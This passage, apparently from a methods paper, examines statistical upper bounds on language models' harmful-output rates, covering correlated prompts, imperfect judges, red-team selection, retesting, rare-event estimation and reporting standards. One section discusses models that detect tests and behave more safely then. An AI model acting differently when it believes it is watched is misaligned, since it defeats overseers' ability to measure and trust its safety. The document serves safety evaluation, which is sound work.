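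For the 100 chosen prompts, the exact bound after a clean sample still holds. Let θᵢ be the harm rate of prompt i, and suppose there are m prompts with k outputs each. The probability that every output is harmless is the product of (1 − θᵢ)^k over all the prompts. The geometric mean of a set of nonnegative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so

[∏ (1 − θᵢ)]^(1/m) ≤ 1 − θ̄

where θ̄ is the average harm rate. Raising both sides to the power mk gives

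∏ (1 − θᵢ)^k ≤ (1 − θ̄)^(mk)

The right-hand side is the probability of a clean sample in mk independent tests at the average rate. So if that average is above 0.299%, a clean sample of 1,000 has a probability below 5%, however much the harm rate varies between prompts. For example, if 100 prompts are each tested 10 times, and one has a harm rate of 30% while the other 99 have none, the average is 0.3%. The probability of a clean sample is then 0.7^10, or 2.8%, rather than about 5%.

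The bound's coverage can be far below its nominal level for the population of prompts. If each prompt produces harm either every time or never, the nine extra outputs per prompt add no information, and the developer has effectively run 100 tests. The exact bound for 100 clean tests is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. If the developer instead reports 0.299% and the true rate is just above that, 74% of samples are clean and give a bound below the true rate, so coverage is only 26%.

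No pattern of harm rates is worse than this one. If P is the harm rate of a randomly drawn prompt, the chance that its 10 outputs are all harmless is the average of (1 − P)^10. That average is at most the average of 1 − P, which is 1 − θ. The chance that all 100 prompts produce only harmless outputs is then at most (1 − θ)^100, so the 2.95% bound has full coverage however the rates vary.

Real prompts usually fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians often describe the overlap by ρ, the correlation between verdicts on two outputs from the same prompt, and calculate an effective sample size:

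n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 outputs count as 526 independent tests, which gives a bound of 0.57%. The formula behind that count corrects the variance of the observed share of harmful outputs, but when a sample contains none, the bound depends on the probability of seeing none. If the prompts' rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, that probability is the same as for about 700 independent tests, and the bound is 0.43%.

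A clean sample does not reveal ρ, because its verdicts do not vary. Keller and colleagues studied 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, describes two sets of tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On one set, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their performance differed more from question to question. Researchers can separate those two sources of variation when successes and failures are both common, but after 1,000 harmless outputs, any estimate of each source depends on what they assume.

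The correlation is probably high. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Harm rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm rate of about one in eight million on Llama-3.1-8B, but one of its paraphrases had a rate of 28%. A developer who repeated the original request thousands of times would learn almost nothing about the paraphrase's harm rate.

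The simplest correction is to draw a new prompt for every test. With 1,000 independently drawn prompts and one output each, the bound for the population is again 0.299%. But changing a few words in a template does not create an independent prompt. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates and the bound is meant to cover other templates too, the worst-case sample size is 20 and the bound is 13.9%.

An informative prior can hide the information lost to clustering. When clustering cuts the effective sample from 1,000 tests to 100, the exact bound becomes ten times as high, but the developer's credible bound rises only from 0.027% to 0.030%, because the prior's 10,000 imaginary tests are unaffected. Giving each prompt its own prior does not fix this, because those priors together imply a prior on the average rate.

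### Judges that make mistakes

Let s be the probability that the judge flags a harmful output, and f the probability that it flags a harmless one. The probability that a test produces a flag is then

sθ + f(1 − θ)

After 1,000 tests with no flags, the exact 95% upper bound on the probability that an output is flagged is 0.299%. This probability is at least sθ, where θ is the harm rate and s is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, so the harm rate is at most 0.299%/s. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, the bound becomes 0.374%. Ignoring the misses would reduce coverage to about 91% at true harm rates just above 0.299%, because about 9% of 1,000-test samples would have no flags.

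False alarms instead make the bound too high. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a model that never causes harm would get about five flags in 1,000 tests, which give an exact bound of 1.05%. When harm is rare, people can review every flagged output and remove the mistakes. If they reject all five flags, the bound returns to 0.374%. To find the judge's misses, they would have to read the hundreds of outputs that it passed.

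Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show how large these errors can be. They attacked two Llama models and collected 1,040 outputs. One researcher, following a written guideline, labeled 48 of them harmful. They also ran eight automated judges on the same outputs, and the table uses their error counts for four of those judges. Its last column assumes that people review every flagged output and that the share of harmful outputs each judge caught is exact.

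| Automated judge | Harmful outputs caught, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Bound after 1,000 tests with no confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 0.32% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 0.35% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 0.53% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 1.10% |

Some of the misses reflect different definitions of harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness, while only five developed their own. When they scored outputs from 1 to 5 with another judge, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% if only a score of 5 did. A developer therefore has to choose the definition and the cut-off before correcting the judge's errors.

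When people cannot review every flag, a formula can remove the average effect of both kinds of error:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies an equivalent formula to accuracy scores. It estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set of outputs that people have also labeled, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the interval. In one case, the judge correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 calibration examples are needed to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval of that width may be narrow enough to compare accuracy scores, but it is much too wide for harm rates below 1%.

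In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a similar correction to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They make the test stricter when the calibration set is small. They prove that the risk of certifying an unsafe model is at most the chosen significance level plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. They note that the normal approximations behind this result may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds in that case.

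Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when a large set of machine-judged outputs gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone. If the limit and the true harm rate are both about 0.1% and the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.05% to meet the condition. The lowest false-alarm rate in the table is 0.6%, more than ten times that threshold. These judges can still save work by selecting outputs for people to review, but statistically correcting their raw verdicts would be less informative than using a modest set of human labels.

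To estimate the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, developers need examples of harmful outputs. If the harm rate is 0.1%, a random set of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none. Developers can instead collect harmful examples from other models or from stronger attacks. The method of Lee and colleagues allows this, but only if the judge is as accurate on those examples as on outputs from the model under test.

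That condition may not hold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's accuracy can vary between models, and that a mismatch between calibration and test outputs can cause bias that the paper's diagnostics would miss. In Wan and colleagues' data, for example, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful outputs from Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama 3, mostly because it missed misinformation. Calibrating on Llama 2 would give a bound of 0.39% for Llama 3, instead of the 0.78% obtained from Llama 3's own figures.

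If the calibration examples do represent the test, the developer can keep full coverage by splitting the 5% risk of error in advance between the judge's catch rate and the flag rate. Suppose the judge caught 80 of 100 harmful examples. Allowing a 1% risk for the catch rate gives it an exact lower limit of 69%. Allowing the remaining 4% for the flag rate gives it an upper bound of 0.321% after a sample with no flags. Dividing 0.321% by 69% gives a 95% upper bound of 0.47% on the harmful-output rate, compared with 0.374% if the catch rate were known to be exactly 80%.

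### Attacks chosen to succeed

Red-teamers select prompts that they expect to cause harm, so a clean sample bounds the harm rate for attacks of that kind. The common assumption that ordinary use must be safer is plausible when the harm is helping someone build a weapon, because few users ask for this. It is less plausible when the model can cause harm without being asked to, for example by inventing a drug dose. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of flattery and false statements using requests that did not seek harmful content.

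Suppose 1% of ordinary requests resemble the attacks. If 1,000 attack tests produce no harmful outputs, that 1% contributes at most 0.003% to the overall harm rate. The attack tests give no information about the other 99%, which need a separate sample.

If the developer knows how common each kind of prompt is in ordinary use and in the red-team sample, reweighting can relate the two harm rates. Let w(x) be the probability of prompt x in ordinary use divided by its probability in the red-team sample. The harm rate in ordinary use is the average, over red-team prompts, of w(x) times the harm rate of prompt x. If w(x) is never more than c, the rate in ordinary use is at most c times the red-team rate. Multiplying the exact bound on the red-team rate by c therefore gives a bound on the rate in ordinary use with at least the same coverage.

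The resulting bound can be much looser. If everyday questions make up 95% of ordinary use but only 5% of the red-team prompts, and attacks make up the rest of each, everyday questions get a weight of 19. The bound after 1,000 clean tests is then 19 × 0.299%, or 5.7%. The sample contains only about 50 everyday questions, and reweighting cannot make up for the small number. If some requests occur in ordinary use but never in the red-team sample, c is infinite and this method gives no bound.

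Reweighting also fails when nobody knows the probability of choosing each prompt. Many attack programs search for a prompt that works by repeatedly changing one, rather than drawing prompts from a stated source. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A successful search proves that harm is possible, but a failed search doesn't provide a count that the binomial formula can use.

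Real attackers can also retry a prompt. If a red-team sample supports a bound of 0.299% per attempt, an attacker who draws a prompt from the same source and runs it 100 times could have up to a 26% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.00299)^100). A developer worried about persistent attackers should bound the chance of success over a realistic number of attempts. Each test is then a series of attempts on a newly drawn prompt.

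### Retesting until the sample is clean

Developers usually respond to harmful outputs by changing the model and testing it again. If they publish only the first clean round, the stated level no longer describes how they reached the result. Suppose the true rate stays just above 0.299% because the changes do nothing. Each round of 1,000 new tests has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean round in ten is

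1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The developer would then report a false bound of 0.299% with 40% probability instead of 5%. The probability of a false report is higher for methods with weaker coverage. At the harmful-output rate where the Jeffreys bound fails in about 15% of samples, ten rounds give a 79% chance of a false report.

Reusing the same prompts is worse still. Suppose three of 1,000 prompts produce harmful outputs and the developer trains the model to refuse only those three. Rerunning the same prompts will produce no harmful outputs if the model responds to the other 997 as before, but the harm rate on new prompts may have hardly changed. The 1,000 prompts have become part of the training process and are no longer a random sample.

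One remedy is to keep a set of prompts sealed until the model is final, then run the set once. If the run produces no harmful outputs, the ordinary bound of 0.299% applies, however many rounds of development came before. Otherwise, the developer needs another sealed set and has to account for the extra attempt.

A developer who plans several rounds of testing can divide the 5% risk of error among them in advance. With at most ten rounds and 0.5% for each, a clean round of 1,000 new tests gives a bound of 0.53%. If the number of rounds has no limit, round j can receive a risk of 0.05/[j(j + 1)], which adds up to 0.05 over all rounds. A clean first round then gives a bound of 0.37%, and a clean tenth round gives 0.77%. The coverage guarantee holds even though the model changes between rounds, because each round has its own limit on the risk of error. Bounds that are valid under any stopping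 rule are not enough by themselves, because they assume the model stays the same while results are combined.

### Models that detect a test

A model may behave more safely when it detects that someone is testing it. Let d be the share of tests it recognizes, and suppose it never produces harm in those tests. If recognition is unrelated to how harmful the output would otherwise have been, the harm rate in testing is (1 − d)θ. A clean sample of 1,000 then supports a bound of 0.299%/(1 − d) on the rate in real use:

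| Share of tests the model recognizes | Bound on the rate in real use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.299% |
| 50% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 30% |

This resembles the correction for a judge that misses harm, but d is much harder to estimate because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, whereas a person can label an output as harmful. Blatantly harmful requests may also be the easiest tests to recognize, which would make even the corrected bounds too low. If the model recognizes every test, clean results from any number of tests are compatible with any harm rate in use.

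More tests of the same kind do not help. Developers can make it harder for a model to detect a test by building tests from real conversations, as in OpenAI's simulation of deployment, but the forecast for calculator hacking there was still about 21 times too low. A gap like this shows that the test differs from real use in some way that affects the rate, whether or not the model noticed the test. The most direct check is to judge a random sample of outputs from real use after a limited release, although by then some users have already been exposed to the risk.

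### Estimating rates too small to sample

Even a perfect sample of 1,000 tests gives little information about rates near one in a million. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates from far fewer outputs than direct sampling would require. These methods get more information from each output but rely on assumptions that an exact bound does not need.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw outputs from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which harm is common, then correct for the change. If p(x) is the original model's probability of output x and q(x) is the unsafe version's, the estimate from k outputs is

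θ̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. To create the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and add the difference as it writes. They can also mix the two models' word probabilities, or return to the original model partway through an answer.

Suppose the original model produces harmful outputs 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time, with every harmful output made more likely by the same factor. About 100 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are then harmful, and the resulting estimate of the original model's rate is typically off by about 9%. The original model would have a 5% chance of producing any harmful output in 500 attempts. Across several open models, Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.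 The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators often cannot use it.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the unsafe version by adjusting the model's weights. Each training step rewards a measurable sign that the rare event is getting closer and penalizes departures from the original model. The penalty grows when a few outputs start to dominate the estimate. The method needs no examples of the rare event, which may be almost impossible to collect.

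They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were simple, such as whether a particular word fragment appears in the output, because their true probabilities had to be verifiable. For events of this kind with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

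Multiplying each estimate by 16 would give a form of average coverage over an artificial set of events, but it would not guarantee a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of a particular model. The factor is an average over the events tested, and the error was larger for some of them. Harmful advice can also take many more forms than a chosen word fragment.

Importance sampling has a more basic limit. Both models' probabilities add up to one, so an unsafe version that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely. If some of those less likely outputs are harmful, the estimate will usually miss them. Suppose the unsafe version almost never produces half of the original model's harmful outputs. Nearly every run will then give about half the true rate, and the results will vary so little that they look precise. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that one cannot certify from the observed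 weights that the method has covered unobserved routes to the event.

For the same reason, importance sampling cannot by itself give a bound much below 0.299% from 1,000 outputs and keep full coverage. Without assumptions about which outputs are harmful, every harmful output could be one that the unsafe version produces no more often than the original does. Sampling from the unsafe version would then be at least as likely to miss all the harmful outputs as ordinary sampling.

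Extrapolation is another way to estimate small rates. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that each test prompt elicits harm, then predict the highest p in a much larger set of prompts. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises, among high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

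In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so about 66% would have held as upper bounds. A simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues gave no uncertainty estimates and assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. In most of their experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, so it excluded other ways of giving the same information.

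Logit interpolation extrapolates across mixtures of two models instead of across sample sizes. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. Researchers mix the logits of the original model with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and measure how often each mixture complies. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the mixture approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate.

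They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The aim was to identify the requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit interpolation matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it outperformed importance sampling. However, the experiment measured only how well the method ranks requests, and a method can rank them well even if its estimated rates are all ten times too low. The straight-line pattern has also been observed but not proved, so the extrapolated rate has no coverage guarantee.

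These estimates could still inform a prior, provided the prior reflects how wrong they tend to be. Suppose one of the methods estimates a harm rate of 0.01%, and its error is normal on a logarithmic scale, with an 86% chance of being within a factor of ten. The 86% comes from the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which concerned a different quantity, so this is only an illustration. The resulting prior has a 95% upper bound of 0.13%, which falls to about 0.06% after 1,000 tests with no harmful outputs.

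When the true rate is 0.1%, the developer's prior gives almost no coverage. This wider prior gives 63% coverage, because a single harmful output raises the bound to about 0.16%. No method can have higher coverage at that rate if its bound is below 0.1% when the sample contains no harmful outputs.

Refuting an upper bound requires a reliable lower bound on the same rate. Nazeri and colleagues prove such lower bounds for a single prompt. They treat the possible outputs as a tree in which each branch adds a word or part of a word, with a probability given by the model. A search explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. When the judge finds the text so far harmful, the search adds the probability of generating that text to a running total and explores that branch no further. The counted branches do not overlap, so the total cannot exceed the true harm rate as long as the judge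 is right and text that has become harmful stays harmful. Under those conditions, a poor search makes the lower bound less useful but still valid.

For a request about robbing a bank, 1,000 generated tokens from Llama 3.2 3B gave a lower bound of 1.3 in a million on the harmful-output rate at one sampling setting. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced no harmful output, and its exact interval ran from zero to 10%. The new lower bound disproves any claim that the rate for this prompt is below one in a million, but it would not disprove an upper bound of 0.027%, which is about 200 times higher.

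A lower bound for one prompt can also refute a bound for a whole set. If a developer reports an average harm rate of at most 0.027% over 100 fixed prompts, and someone proves that one of those prompts has a rate of at least 3%, the average must be at least 0.03%. The reported bound is then false, whatever prior the developer used.

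## What a calibrated report would state

A reader who doubts a developer's upper bound needs to know what the developer measured, how many tests it ran and how much the prior contributed. Developers seldom publish all of this. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because drug companies choose the priors for trials of their own products.

### What developers publish now

Developers often summarize tests for harmful outputs as a percentage or a comparison with an earlier model. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use prompts meant to get around a model's refusal to help with hacking. An upper bound on the failure rate also depends on the number of requests tested. If 17 of 200 requests got through, the exact 95% upper bound would be 12.5%, compared with 9.6% if 170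 of 2,000 got through.

Reporting the percentage of harmless answers can also make a large relative change in harmful ones look small. *Section 8*, which summarizes the appendix to Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. Its rate of harmful responses was therefore 2.16%, nearly three times Opus 4.6's rate of about 0.8%. That difference would be one or two answers with 100 requests per model, which could easily be chance, and about 140 answers with 10,000.

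Summaries may use words instead of numbers. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as having "high harmless response rates" on single harmful requests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An upper bound would show how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a given number of tests with no failures.

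Kaur reviewed nine documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result, from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, gave an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how far the tests depended on one another.

Even the Claude 2 result is ambiguous. Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of prompts counted as harmful is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as harmful whenever at least one of its five responses was, that number could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses.

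### A precedent from drug trials

A company that tests its own drug profits from a favorable result, as does a developer that tests its own model. The closest precedent for handling priors from such a company is *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration released in January. Its recommendations are nonbinding, and *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"* (2026) still cited it as a draft in October.

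In a conventional trial, the company almost always limits the Type I error rate, which is the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective, to 2.5% across all the main and secondary outcomes. In a Bayesian trial, the company usually declares success if the posterior probability of a sufficient benefit exceeds some level c. It can calibrate the trial by choosing c so that the Type I error rate stays at 2.5%. FDA considers this calibration appropriate when Bayesian calculations only help to run a complicated adaptive trial, and potentially useful when the prior contains no relevant knowledge.

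Calibration is not always necessary when an informative prior brings in outside evidence, as long as the company and the FDA agree to go without it. They can then interpret the posterior probability directly and ask, for example, whether a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough. They can also set the threshold for approval by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

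Without calibration, the company judges the trial by averages over a prior, such as the share of positive conclusions that would be correct. As shown earlier, these averages always look good if the true values are drawn from the same prior used to analyze the data. FDA therefore distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company uses for its results, from design priors, which supply the true values in simulations. FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

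The same check is useful for a harm rate. Suppose a regulator approves a model when the developer's 95% credible bound is below 0.05%, which happens when 1,000 tests produce at most one harmful output. If true rates follow the developer's prior, which has a mean of 0.01%, 0.6% of approved models have a true rate above 0.05%. If true rates instead follow a design prior of the same shape with a mean of 0.02%, the share is 7%, and with a mean of 0.05% it is 31%.

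### What the company has to settle in advance

FDA wants a company to submit its plan for a Bayesian analysis as early as possible, so that the agency can comment before the trial begins. For an informative prior, the plan should include:

- the full prior, with its parameters, its assumptions and the reasons for them
- every outside source of evidence, including unfavorable ones, and the reason for leaving any source out
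- a measure of how much the prior influences the result, such as the number of patients it is worth
- the way the analysis will handle data that conflict with the prior
- a range of reasonable alternative priors

The company should later report its results under other priors and supply its code. According to *bayprior* (2026), which presents software for documenting priors, the European Medicines Agency's 2018 paper on pediatric trials requires companies to quantify how much information a prior adds relative to the new data and to investigate the Type I error rate.

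The FDA also warns about priors that determine a trial's result before it starts. If a company gave adult results full weight in a trial on children, the adult evidence alone would often meet the criteria for success, regardless of the results in children. The developer's prior in the running example has this fault, since 1,000 clean tests lower its bound only from 0.030% to 0.027%.

The usual remedy is to discount the prior, but a developer has to state exactly how, because two methods that both give the old evidence "one percent weight" can move the bound in opposite directions. One method in the guidance raises the prior density to a power below one. With a power of 1/100, the developer's prior becomes roughly Beta(1, 101), and the bound after 1,000 clean tests rises tenfold, to 0.27%. If the developer instead divides both parameters of the original prior by 100, so that each imaginary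 earlier test counts as a hundredth of a test, the bound falls about ninetyfold, to 0.0003%.

Another method mixes the informative prior with a vague one, which gains weight if the informative prior predicts the data badly. If the developer gives 90% of the weight to Beta(1, 9,999) and 10% to the uniform prior, the bound after three harmful outputs in 1,000 tests is 0.44%, compared with 0.07% without the mixture. After a clean sample, however, the mixture leaves the bound at 0.027%, because the informative prior predicted that result well. At a true rate of 0.1%, the mixture raises coverage only from 0.06% to 8%.

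*Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) notes that strict control of the error rate tends to reduce the gain from outside evidence substantially, or even cancel it. For a clean sample it cancels the gain completely, because no bound with full coverage can be below 0.299%. The paper also describes a compromise that lets the error rate rise to a cap set in advance. In the running example, a 10% cap on the rate of false bounds would allow a bound as low as 0.230%. The paper's own design allows a higher error rate but keeps a frequentist analysis available, so that readers can see what the outside data contributed.

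Some Bayesians object to any mixing of Bayesian and frequentist methods. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that tying Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates causes confusion because decision-makers need posterior probabilities. The FDA advises against using the Type I error rate to measure a prior's influence, partly on the grounds that a prior that assumes an effect should not be judged by what happens when there is none.

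These are good reasons to keep the credible level as it is instead of raising it until the bound reaches the desired frequentist coverage. Readers who reject the prior still need to know the bound's coverage, so a developer can publish the credible bound unaltered and state the coverage beside it.

The FDA precedent only partly applies to language models. FDA's first example of borrowing is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, whose final trial used data from an earlier trial of the same product. A new language model is a different product from its predecessor. The company also discusses the prior with FDA before the trial, while a developer who publishes a safety bound may have nobody to discuss the prior with.

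### The items of the report

The format below is a proposal for a single harm category. No regulator or standards body has adopted it. It overlaps with Kaur's 22-field template, which includes the exact bound and the prior odds between two rates but has no field for the judge's errors, the stopping rule, or a credible bound and its coverage.

The report should first specify the harm rate being estimated by stating the model version, the source of the prompts, the sampling settings and what counts as harm, since the rate depends on all of them. It should then give the number of tests and the number of harmful outputs as whole numbers, so that readers can recompute the exact bound and apply any prior they like.

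The developer should also state the unit of independence, meaning what it drew afresh for each test. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred attacks, each building on the last. Together they count as one trial, and an independent repetition would need a new start with a different operator or random seed. If several outputs share a prompt or template, the report should give the number of groups as well as the number of outputs. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the dependence instead.

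The developer should report the judge's accuracy, because missed harms make the bound too low. The catch rate should include the counts, since 8 out of 10 and 800 out of 1,000 are both 80% but justify different corrections. The developer should also say where the labeled examples came from.

Readers need the stopping rule to judge whether the exact bound applies. The description of the rule should cover earlier rounds of testing, because finding no harmful outputs in the tenth round is weaker evidence than finding none in the first.

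The report should state the prior's full formula, its sources and the date the developer fixed it. To prove the date, a developer could deposit the prior with an outside organization before testing. The report should also give the bound that the prior produces without any tests, because the number of imaginary tests the prior is equivalent to is a poor guide to its influence.

A report should give the credible bound and the exact bound together, because a large gap between them means that most of the claim comes from the prior.

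Coverage varies with the true rate, so the report should give it at the rate where a decision would change. A regulator who rejects models with a harm rate above 0.05% needs the coverage at 0.05%. Coverage at 0.01%, where the developer's bound always holds, could reassure the regulator without showing how often the bound fails at 0.05%.

Finally, the developer should state the prior belief a skeptical reader would need to accept the claim, because people can discuss that figure without studying the prior's formula.

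The table completes the report for the running example, with a decision threshold of 0.05%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Probability that one fresh output, for a prompt drawn at random from the stated source, is harmful |
| Counts | 0 harmful outputs in 1,000 tests |
| Unit of independence | One prompt with one output |
| Judge accuracy | No errors assumed; if the judge catches exactly 80% of harmful outputs, the exact bound is 0.374% |
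| Stopping rule | 1,000 tests, fixed in advance, one round; the ratio bound, which allows stopping at any time, is 0.309% |
| Prior | Beta(1, 9,999), fixed before the first test; 95% bound without tests: 0.030% |
| 95% credible bound | 0.027%; using only a 90% belief that the rate is at most 0.01%: 0.085% |
| 95% exact bound | 0.299% |
| Coverage at a true rate of 0.05% | Credible bound: 9%; exact bound: 100% |
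| Belief needed to accept 0.027% | 94% that the rate is at most 0.01%; 95% without the tests |

A short summary for readers who skip the table could run as follows:

> No harmful output occurred in 1,000 independent tests. Without a prior, the 95% upper bound on the harmful-output rate is 0.299%. Our prior lowers the bound to 0.027%, but if the true rate were 0.05%, a bound calculated with this prior would be too low in 91% of samples.

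The credible bound is below the regulator's threshold and the exact bound is above it, so the decision depends entirely on the prior. Without a prior, the developer would need about 5,990 clean tests to meet the threshold.

### Many harm categories

Developers usually test for several kinds of harm, such as help with weapons, fraud and self-harm. If a developer tests 20 categories and gives each a 95% bound, the chance that all 20 bounds are true can be far below 95%. Suppose each category has its own 1,000 independent tests and a true rate just above 0.299%. Each category then has a 5% chance of showing no harmful outputs and getting a bound below its true rate. The chance of at least one such false bound is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

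To make all the bounds true together with at least 95% probability, the developer can divide the 5% risk by the number of categories. With 20 categories, each gets a risk of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The bound for a clean sample is then

1 − 0.0025^(1/n) ≈ 5.99/n

or 0.597% for 1,000 tests. The rule of three has become a rule of six. The factor is exactly two in the approximation because 0.0025 is 0.05², so its logarithm is twice as large. To bring each bound back to 0.299%, the developer needs 2,000 clean tests per category. The cost rises slowly after that: with 100 categories, the bound is about 7.6/n.

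This correction works even if the categories are related, because the probability that at least one bound fails never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. The developer can also divide the risk unequally, as long as it does so before testing. If one category gets a risk of 2% and the other 19 share the remaining 3% equally, the bound after 1,000 clean tests is 0.39% for the first and 0.64% for each of the others.

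No correction is necessary if the developer judges the same 1,000 outputs for all 20 harms and finds none. The exact bound for harm of any kind is then 0.299%, and no single category can have a higher rate than the total. But this bound applies only to the shared source of prompts. Prompts about weapons provide little evidence about self-harm, so red-team tests usually need a separate sample for each category. Dividing 1,000 tests equally among 20 categories leaves 50 for each, and the joint bound is then 11.3%.

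The credible bound needs the same adjustment. If every category uses the developer's prior, a 99.75% credible level gives an upper bound of 0.054% for each category with a clean sample, twice the original figure.

Whether to use the joint level depends on the claim. A customer who cares about only one kind of harm can use the ordinary bound for that category, provided they chose it without looking at the results. A developer who says the model is safe in every category needs the joint bound. A developer who highlights the best results also needs it, because choosing the clean samples from 20 has the same effect as retesting until one is clean.

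### Letting readers apply their own priors

Eddings suggests that researchers report the likelihood, which is the probability of the results at each possible rate. This also suits safety tests, because each reader can combine the likelihood with their own prior.

Kaur uses the ratio of two likelihoods to measure how much a test result should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader is deciding between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%, and sees that all 520 prompts in AdvBench produced harmless outputs. The ratio is

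[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

The reader multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%, which is a small change for a result that sounds impressive.

The ratio for the 1,000 clean tests of the running example is 0.61, which affects readers as follows:

| Probability of 0.1%, rather than 0.05%, before the tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
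|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 85% |

All three readers accept the same evidence, though they disagree about the model. None of them could do this calculation if the developer published only its own credible bound.

Whether one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean sample depends on the rates being compared. With 520 prompts, one harmful output multiplies the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by 1.54, a larger change than a clean sample makes. When comparing 1% with 0.5%, the clean sample is stronger evidence. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower rate is half that. This higher rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 1,000 prompts it is about 0.07%.

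Readers can also work out how much evidence a decision requires. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the reader starts with even odds, the tests must cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 100 to justify release. Distinguishing a harmful-output rate of 1% from 0.5% to that standard takes 915 clean tests. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204, and 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

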